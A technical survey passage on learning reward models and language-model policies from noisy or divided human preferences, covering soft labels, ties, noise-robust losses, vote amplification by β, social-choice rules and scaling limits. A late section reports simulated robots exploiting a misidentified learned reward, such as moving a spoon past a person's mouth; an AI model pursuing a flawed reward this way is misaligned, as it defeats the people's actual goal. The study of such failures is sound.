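GDPO doesn't recover η. For any q above one half, widening the gap lowers the loss, so the soft label controls how strongly each pair widens the gap but doesn't set a target for it. The paper presents this as an advantage because fitting η accurately can leave the language model's most probable response in a region that was common in the training data but had low reward, and GDPO's wider gaps shift that response towards high reward. A weaker penalty for diverging from the reference model would have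 a similar effect without distorting the preference probabilities.

Ignoring even pairs also discards what they reveal about the reward gap, whereas soft-label log loss uses it by pulling the two scores together.

GDPO also has a problem with small panels. If three annotators toss coins, the majority share q averages 75%, so the factor 2q − 1 averages 0.5 when it should be zero. Ordinary log loss is linear in the label, so these chance majorities cancel out over many pairs. The paper's experiments didn't test this problem because a language model supplied the soft labels. In those experiments, GDPO consistently beat the baselines, including DPO, and helped most where moderately confident labels were in the majority.

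### Degrees of preference and ties

Collecting several votes is expensive, so some projects ask one person for a more detailed answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turned each answer into a number, from 1 for "better" through 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same" down to 0. They trained a reward model on these numbers as if they were soft labels.

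This recovers η if annotators' average number equals η on every pair. Log loss is linear in the label, so only this average matters with unlimited data. With limited data, more detailed answers can help because they vary less around the average. Liu and colleagues proved that more detailed answers reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

The assumption about averages is doubtful. If all ten readers find response a slightly better, η is 1, but their average label is 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of giving their own, and they may be bad at that.

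In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues took preference probabilities from a large reward model and used them to generate labels with different levels of detail. The experiment tested the benefit of more detailed labels. It did not test the assumption that labels have the right average, because these labels were constructed to have it. The baseline was a reward model trained on two-way labels, not DPO. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test pairs from other sources.

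| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The probability itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |

Another experiment used 32,768 training pairs and varied the share of ties. With no ties, the Gemma model ranked 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but its log loss against the large model's probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. It had learned the order but was extremely overconfident. With 25% ties, accuracy rose to 94.7% and the loss fell to 0.60. On RewardBench, adding ties sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so the clearest benefit was in the probabilities. Training only on ties failed because giving everything the same score fits such data perfectly.

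Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, gave ties a probability of their own. Their model, which builds on work by Rao and Kupper from 1967, uses a threshold t. If g is the reward gap in favour of a, then

P(a wins) = logistic(g − t) and P(b wins) = logistic(−g − t),

and a tie takes the remaining probability. With t = 0.5, two equally good responses tie 24% of the time. At a gap of 0.85, a wins 59% of comparisons, b wins 21%, and the other 21% are ties. The method requires tie labels and a value for t, and it assumes that the same threshold applies to every prompt and person. Guo and colleagues found that the results changed little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.8.

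They compared their method with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter language model. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their method ranked 78.5% of test pairs correctly when 17% of the training pairs were ties, against 76.3% for DPO. Without ties, their method scored 76.8% and DPO scored 77.5%. On UltraFeedback, their method beat DPO by 1.4 points with 20% ties and by 0.8 points without ties. But DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner, which put it at a disadvantage. A fairer baseline would give ties a soft label of 0.5, which needs no threshold.

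The UltraFeedback ties also came from equal quality scores, which can hide a consistent preference, as they did in HelpSteer2.

The threshold also distorts the probabilities when the data contain no ties. With t = 0.5, a pair whose recorded labels split 70/30 gets a reward gap of 1.09 instead of 0.85, because the loss requires the winner's reward to exceed the loser's by a margin.

### Losses that preserve only the order

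A model used only for ranking does not have to recover η. It only has to be order-consistent, which means that on every pair it prefers the response with η above one half. Statisticians call a loss classification-calibrated if minimising its expected value on a single pair always makes the model prefer that response. Log loss has this property, and so does the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − g), where g is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner. Minimising the hinge loss gives a gap of 1 whether η is 0.55 or 0.95, so η cannot be recovered from the size of the gap.

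Nishimori and colleagues concentrate on symmetric losses, for which the loss at g and the loss at −g always add up to a constant K. If ℓ(g) is the loss, its average under random flips is

(1 − ε) ℓ(g) + ε ℓ(−g) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(g) + εK.

Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies each model's expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant, so the model with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. This holds even if ε is unknown, as long as it is below one half and the same for all pairs. Log loss doesn't have this property, because the loss for a confident mistake grows without limit.

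The sigmoid loss, a symmetric loss, is the probability that the model gives to the response that lost. If the first response in a pair wins with probability η and the model gives it probability p, the average loss is η(1 − p) + (1 − η)p. This is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 1 whenever η is above one half. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty on both a 55/45 split and a 95/5 split, and you can't tell from the trained scores where readers disagree.

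Nishimori and colleagues also claim that any scoring function that minimises a classification-calibrated loss ranks all responses correctly, provided that the majorities agree with some true reward and every pair can appear. The earlier example with A, B and C is a counterexample. It meets both conditions and log loss is classification-calibrated, yet the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. The proof works pair by pair, but the gaps between scores can't be set separately for each pair. The claim holds if one set of scores can minimise the loss on all pairs at once.

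The sigmoid loss passes this test in the example. As the gaps between A, B and C widen, its average falls towards 0.30, and only the order A, B, C can reach that limit. But if something keeps the gaps small, the sigmoid loss is almost a straight line in g, so it ranks responses by their number of wins, as log loss did, and puts B first again.

The assumption that labels flip at random also covers fewer kinds of noise than it appears to. Nishimori and colleagues allow one flip rate when the first-listed response is better and another when the second is, and argue that swapping the two responses at random makes the rates equal. This works if the listing order has nothing to do with the responses, but it fails for one of their examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose 40% of judgements favour GPT-4's response on merit, and bias reverses 40% of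 the others. The recorded share for GPT-4 is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and swapping the responses doesn't change it.

Symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss, did well in tests with randomly flipped labels. Nishimori and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that tended to favour the larger digit. With no added flips, log loss ordered 89.8% of test pairs correctly and the sigmoid loss 91.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, log loss ordered 58.3% correctly and the sigmoid loss 68.8%. Log loss would also have found the right order with unlimited data, but these networks went through the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times and could memorise flipped labels. The sigmoid loss gives little weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model, so a network trained with it memorises fewer flipped labels.

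On UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped, the language model trained with the sigmoid loss beat the reference response 60.7% of the time, against 55.5% for DPO. With no added flips, the rates were 63.3% and 60.3%, so more than half of the 5.2-point advantage was present without the added noise.

### Flip rates that vary by pair

The corrections so far assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but people probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore propose FA-DPO, which uses the flip-aware loss with a separate flip rate ε for each pair. A small logistic model predicts ε from the length of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and the reward gap. Training alternates between the logistic model and the language model.

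If the estimated flip rate of a pair is above one half, FA-DPO treats the recorded loser as the likely winner. This can correct systematic mistakes that a uniform rate below one half can't. It also makes the separation between flips and preferences more fragile, because a recorded share of 0.70 is consistent with all of these explanations:

| Preference probability for a | Flip rate | Recorded share for a |
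|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The method can choose between them only because it assumes that preferences follow one pattern across pairs and flips follow another. Xu and colleagues proved that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences given the correct flip rates, and that training converges quickly to the correct flip rates given the correct preference probabilities. Neither result shows that training can recover the preferences and flip rates together when both are unknown at the start.

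Xu and colleagues flipped labels themselves, trained on the noisy labels and tested on clean ones. The table gives a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on UltraFeedback.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO beat DPO by 14 points on a model with 8 billion parameters and by 16 points on one with 7 billion.

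These flips were unusually easy to recognise because they followed a fixed rule, closely related to length. The researchers calculated a flip probability from each pair's features and reversed the label whenever it exceeded 0.8. Results on a second dataset, HH Golden, fit this explanation. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, DPO's accuracy was 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. These scores are close to the roughly 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% expected from a model that had learned the recorded labels perfectly, including the flipping rule. FA-DPO stayed above 98%, so it had learned to separate the rule from the preferences.

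Accuracy also depended on the order of training. With 20% of the labels flipped on HH Golden, accuracy was 77% to 85% when training alternated between the two models from the start, and 97% to 99% when the flip model had a warm-up period first.

Real disagreement may look much like these artificial flips. Suppose most readers prefer detailed answers, but a minority prefer short ones when both answers are long. The minority's labels would contradict the language model's scores mainly on long pairs, which is the pattern the flip model is designed to detect. FA-DPO could then classify honest preferences as errors and train the language model against them. Asking some of the same people again would help distinguish honest preferences from errors.

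## From ranking decisions to the behaviour of the trained model

Suppose a perfectly trained reward model correctly predicts that 70% of readers prefer the short answer about the sky. The best ranking decision puts the short answer first, but it doesn't determine how often a language model should write that answer when users ask. The model could write it every time, 70% of the time, or only for users who seem likely to want it. In RLHF and DPO, the outcome depends heavily on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

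### From vote shares to response odds

As before, ideal penalised training gives each response a probability proportional to q(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β), so it multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by e^(reward gap/β). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log( η/(1 − η) ), which gives

p(a | x) / p(b | x) = [ q(a | x) / q(b | x) ] × ( η/(1 − η) )^(1/β).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for both RLHF and DPO. The table shows how much training multiplies the reference odds. It also shows how often the trained model would write *a* if the reference model gave both responses equal probability and the trained model had to choose between them.

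| η | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 | Share of a at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | about 4,800 | 99.98% |
| 0.80 | 4 | about 1,050,000 | 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51/49 preference split multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 55.

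Pairs with η near 0.5 therefore matter more for the model's behaviour than for ranking. Reversing a pair with an η of 0.52 adds only 4 percentage points to the ranking error. But with β = 0.01 and a neutral reference model, estimating η as 0.48 instead of 0.52 lowers the share of a from 99.97% to 0.03%.

When η is exactly one half, the factor is 1 for every β, so the preference labels don't change the odds the model learned in its earlier training. If the reference model writes a nine times as often as b, the trained model does the same.

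### Following the majority

The best argument for always giving the more popular response is that each user receives only one response. The short answer suits a randomly drawn user 70% of the time. A model that wrote the short answer seven times in ten would suit them only 58% of the time, as in the earlier example of random prediction. Following the majority also removes random mistakes. Slocum and colleagues, who want models to produce more varied responses, accept that some extra weight for the majority helps when disagreement is only noise.

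If 30% of users consistently prefer long answers, a model that always gives short ones will give those users the wrong kind of answer in every conversation. Answers also become less varied when nobody has a strong preference. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained with DPO kept giving the doctor in its stories the same name. They also describe a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. If only the second technique works, a model that always tries the first will fail however many attempts it gets.

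With more than two responses, it isn't obvious what following the majority means. Log loss ranks responses by their total wins, as does the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. It can therefore put first a response that loses a head-to-head vote, as in the earlier example with A, B and C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that reward learning follows the Borda count whenever every pair is equally frequent and each response can have any score.

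Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* says it is, because the Borda count can pass over a response that beats every other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the rule favours compromise responses that most people find acceptable, though these may also be bland. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, objects that the Borda count can put first an option that harms a minority or one that is "dominated". It is right about harm to minorities, but wrong about dominated options if it means options that everybody ranks below some other option, because that other option always has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model can still make this mistake when its scores have to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

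Developers who want to follow head-to-head majorities have two options. The simpler one is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which would put A first in the earlier example, but it discards the size of each majority.

The other is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do as well as possible in head-to-head votes against any rival model. Without a penalty, if one response beats each of the others, even by 51 to 49, the ideal model always gives that response. If the majorities form a symmetrical cycle, as in the Condorcet example, the model gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

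Halpern and colleagues give a worst-case argument for Nash learning. Suppose each person's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and they choose a over b with probability logistic(s × the difference in satisfaction). For large s, the best possible average satisfaction is at most about s/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. For ordinary reward learning without a penalty, the worst-case ratio is at least about s. With s = 20, even the guarantee for Nash learning allows a tenfold loss, so it is of little use for predicting typical cases.

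### Matching the spread of preferences

A second policy is to give each response about as often as people prefer it. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest are split among three other answers. If a model with millions of users gives the minimum-wage answer 99% of the time, it hides how divided people are.

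Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that standard RLHF misses this target even with a perfect reward model. Setting β = 1 removes the amplification but still multiplies the vote odds by the reference odds. They replace the usual penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are. Training then maximises the average of

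r(x, y) − log p(y | x).

The solution is proportional to e^r(x, y), so the odds between two responses are η/(1 − η) whatever probabilities the reference model assigns them. In practice, Xiao and colleagues had to restrict this to responses that resemble natural language. Nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones, so without the restriction they could take up most of the probability even if each had a low reward.

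They measured the divergence between each trained model and the preferences of its reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The method therefore brings models closer to the reward model's preferences, but these are an estimate of people's preferences and may be wrong.

Slocum and colleagues keep part of the reference model's influence. They split the usual penalty into two terms, one with weight α that encourages variety and one with weight β that keeps responses probable under the reference model. The result is

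p(a | x) / p(b | x) = [ q(a | x) / q(b | x) ]^(β/α) × ( η/(1 − η) )^(1/α).

With α = β the method is standard RLHF, and with α = 1 it no longer amplifies the vote. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method gave more variety for a given loss of quality than making DPO's word choices more random. But quality fell as α approached 1, and intermediate values worked best.

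Matching is a poor policy for questions with a right answer. If 20% of annotators prefer a plausible but wrong answer, a model that matches their preferences will give that answer 20% of the time. The result of matching also depends on whether each wording counts as a separate response. Suppose there is one wording of the short answer about the sky and nine equally good wordings of the long one, and 70% of readers prefer the short answer to each of them. A model that matches the 70:30 odds between the short answer and each long wording will give the short answer only 2.33/(2.33 + 9), or 21%, of the time. The standard penalty avoids this counting problem because the reference model divides its probability for the long answer between the nine wordings.

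Near-duplicates can also change the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

### When an even vote hides high stakes

Neither policy accounts for how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else.

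Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of satisfaction when they see the information, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Including it raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But only 20% of users vote for it, so training with β = 0.1 divides the odds that the model includes it by about a million. Matching would show it to only one in five of the students who need it.

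An even vote can hide just as much. Suppose two equally large groups of users judge three responses, and their satisfaction is as follows.

| Response | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| c | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first group prefers a to c and c to b, and the second group has the opposite order. All three head-to-head votes are therefore 50/50, as they would be if every user were indifferent and tossed a coin. Any response would do for indifferent users, but if the table is right, c is the best single response, because a and b each leave half of the users with nothing they wanted. A reward model trained on these votes gives all three the same score, so how often the trained model gives each one depends on the reference model's probabilities.

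Better training on the same labels can't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also found that, except for some unusual distributions, the order can be recovered if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example fails this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

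Linking several answers from the same person helps distinguish a divided population from one of coin-tossers. In the divided population, everyone who chooses a over b also chooses a over c, whereas coin-tossers would do so only half the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that identifying hidden groups of annotators requires rankings of three or more responses, but Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough under some assumptions. Two linked comparisons may be easier and cheaper to collect than a full ranking. How long people take to choose may also indicate how much they care.

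Giving more weight to strong preferences has its own risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators who know that stronger claims count for more also have a reason to exaggerate. Existing methods have a similar problem, because annotators can sometimes gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences.

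A more cautious approach is to avoid responses whose value is in dispute. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each response. They used Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left out which criterion each annotator had used. They call missing information of this kind hidden context. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one.

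| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the bottom of its range roughly halved the rate of the ordinary model trained on both, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The experiment tested only reward models, so a chatbot trained with these scores might behave differently. Judging responses this way would also lower the score of the Pell Grant information, because opinions about it vary so much.

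### Adapting to the user or asking

If people want different things, the obvious solution is to give them different responses. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite preferences, knowing the group reduced the error from 50% to 10%. Knowing the group would also let the college assistant show the grant information to the students who need it.

*MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, each for a different group of annotators, and lets their weights depend on the prompt. *AllotNet* does something similar with annotators' recorded characteristics. A developer still has to choose β because each group has its own minority. If a group splits 60/40, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of its majority by about 58.

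Personalised models need enough data about each user, and storing that data may be intrusive. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Evidence that it helps is still limited, since PRISM-X found only a slight preference for a personalised model over a pooled one.

Even a reward model that predicts a user's choices well may be hard to train against. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, studied this with simulated robots and up to 100 scripted users, who preferred different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. Training a separate robot controller for each user from the same starting point served some users poorly. Kim and Choi then used controllers trained for easier users as starting points for harder ones. Average satisfaction with this method was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best alternative.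 The experiment included no human users or language models, so it shows only that personalised training can create a new disadvantaged group.

A model can ask a question instead of guessing who the user is. A student can say whether they expect to need financial aid, and someone who asks about coffee can say whether they have high blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues classified about a fifth of their divided pairs as having underspecified prompts, so such questions could be useful fairly often. But a question adds a turn, which many users will find annoying when the choice hardly matters, and users may not know the answer or want to give it. Where asking is impractical, a model can include both options in one longer response.

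Many disagreements may not need a question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) looked at 107 prompts for which three annotators had judged whether each response was acceptable. For 79.4% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two annotators. This suggests that choosing a single winner often hides other good answers. But chance agreement could account for part of the result. If each prompt had three responses and each annotator accepted each response with probability 1/2, half of all prompts would meet the same standard.

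### How much noise training can tolerate

All four policies assume that the votes reflect what people want. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested what happens when many labels are wrong. They used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation, and treated a larger reward model's scores as correct. They produced wrong labels in three ways: by reversing labels at random, by making errors more likely on close pairs, and by adding random errors to the scores. They then measured how often the larger reward model scored the trained model's responses above the starting model's.

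- With noise rates below 30%, each additional 10 points of noise reduced the win rate by less than 10 points.
- Above 40%, another 10 points of noise reduced it by 20 to 30 points.
- At 45%, the trained model still won more than half the time.
- At 50%, where the labels were completely random, it won less than half the time.

All three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same rate.

The odds formula produces a similar curve. Suppose everybody prefers a, the reference model is equally likely to write either response, and a share ε of the labels are flipped. With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiment, the ideal model writes a with the following probabilities.

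| Flip rate | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 84.5% |
| 40% | 69.2% |
| 45% | 59.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

Moderate noise has little visible effect because of amplification: when a clear majority of the labels are correct, the model produces the better response nearly every time. This becomes less true as the labels approach an even split. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't explain why random labels made the model worse than before. A model trained on a finite set of random labels still learns whatever patterns they happen to contain.

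Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally failed to reduce the damage from noisy labels. Removing low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise. One reward model defined the correct preferences, so the experiment had no real disagreement to preserve. A project whose annotators disagree on 30% of pairs therefore can't conclude from this experiment that following the majority will do little harm.

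### Models that rank the preferred response lower

The odds formula describes ideal training, and Chen and colleagues found that real models often fall far short of this ideal. They tested openly available language models, and most of those trained on preferences gave the response that people preferred a higher probability than the other response in fewer than 60% of pairs from common datasets. The next table gives results for four models on pairs with known annotator votes. The researchers calculated the ideal accuracy from the odds formula for a range of values of β, and the table shows the median.

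| Measure of probability | Actual accuracy | Median ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 40% to 42% | 93% to 99% |
| Adjusted for length | 53% to 54% | 73% to 98% |

The 40% accuracy is below chance because people often prefer longer responses, while the models assign lower probabilities to longer texts. Adjusting for length raises the models' accuracy to slightly above 50%.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the reference model. Suppose it makes b 10,000 times as likely as a, which is quite possible for two long texts because small differences multiply over hundreds of words. With a 70/30 vote for a and β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of a by about 4,800, so b is still about twice as likely. Under DPO's own measure, which is the change from the reference model, this pair is correctly ordered. In practice, DPO rarely reversed pairs that the reference model had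 in the wrong order, and Chen and colleagues proved that even mild errors in the reference model can be very hard to correct.

These results don't show that preference training fails to improve responses. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy and the share of responses that judges preferred rose together while a model was close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from it. A model may also rarely write either response in a test pair, in which case their relative probability has little effect on what users see.

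Accurate rankings can also lead to bad behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons. The labels came from a known true reward, so they were not in dispute. The researchers then trained one robot controller with the learned reward and another with the true reward.

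| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this behaviour above successful feeding, so the fault was in the reward, not in the robot's training.

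The test pairs came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training pairs, and neither included the behaviour that results when a robot pursues the reward as far as it can. Label noise and irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. Language models normally start from a much better position than these robots, and the penalty keeps them closer to familiar behaviour. But the experiments are a good reason to test a trained model's own responses as well as its reward model's accuracy.

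### How much improvement the labels can support

How far a model can safely move from its reference model depends on how much preference data it has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

improvement ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2fM) } ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, M is the number of compared pairs, and f is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. K is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model that training allows. If fM is 1,000, the second term is about 7.6, so raising K above 7.6 cannot raise the limit and may lower the true reward, because the model exploits errors in its reward model.

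This upper limit is the same for perfect labels and for noisy Bradley–Terry labels. The proof uses only the number of responses that appear in the comparisons, so it can't register how reliable the labels are. Noise does affect the lower bound, which gives an improvement that some method is certain to achieve. With perfect labels, the bound is a fixed constant times

σ √( min{ K, log(f√(2M)) } ).

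With noisy labels, the constant depends on the noise scale divided by σ. The effect of the noise fades as the dataset and K grow, because the method compares every pair within a chosen set of responses and ranks them by their share of wins. Each response is then compared so many times that the errors average out. Preference datasets rarely compare every pair in a set, so a real project may need far more labels to get the same benefit.

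The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to define the true preferences and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, 33.6% of the labels differed from the true preferences. The best achievable improvement still grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest model, the share of variation explained by the square-root curve fell from 99.2% without noise to 95.1% with it, and a curve based on log M fitted the noisy results about as well.

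These percentages describe the curve's shape, not its height, so we can't tell from them how much the noise reduced the reward. They do suggest that the returns from adding labels diminish quickly, with or without noise. If the square-root rule held exactly and passed through zero at M = 1, doubling the improvement obtained with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.
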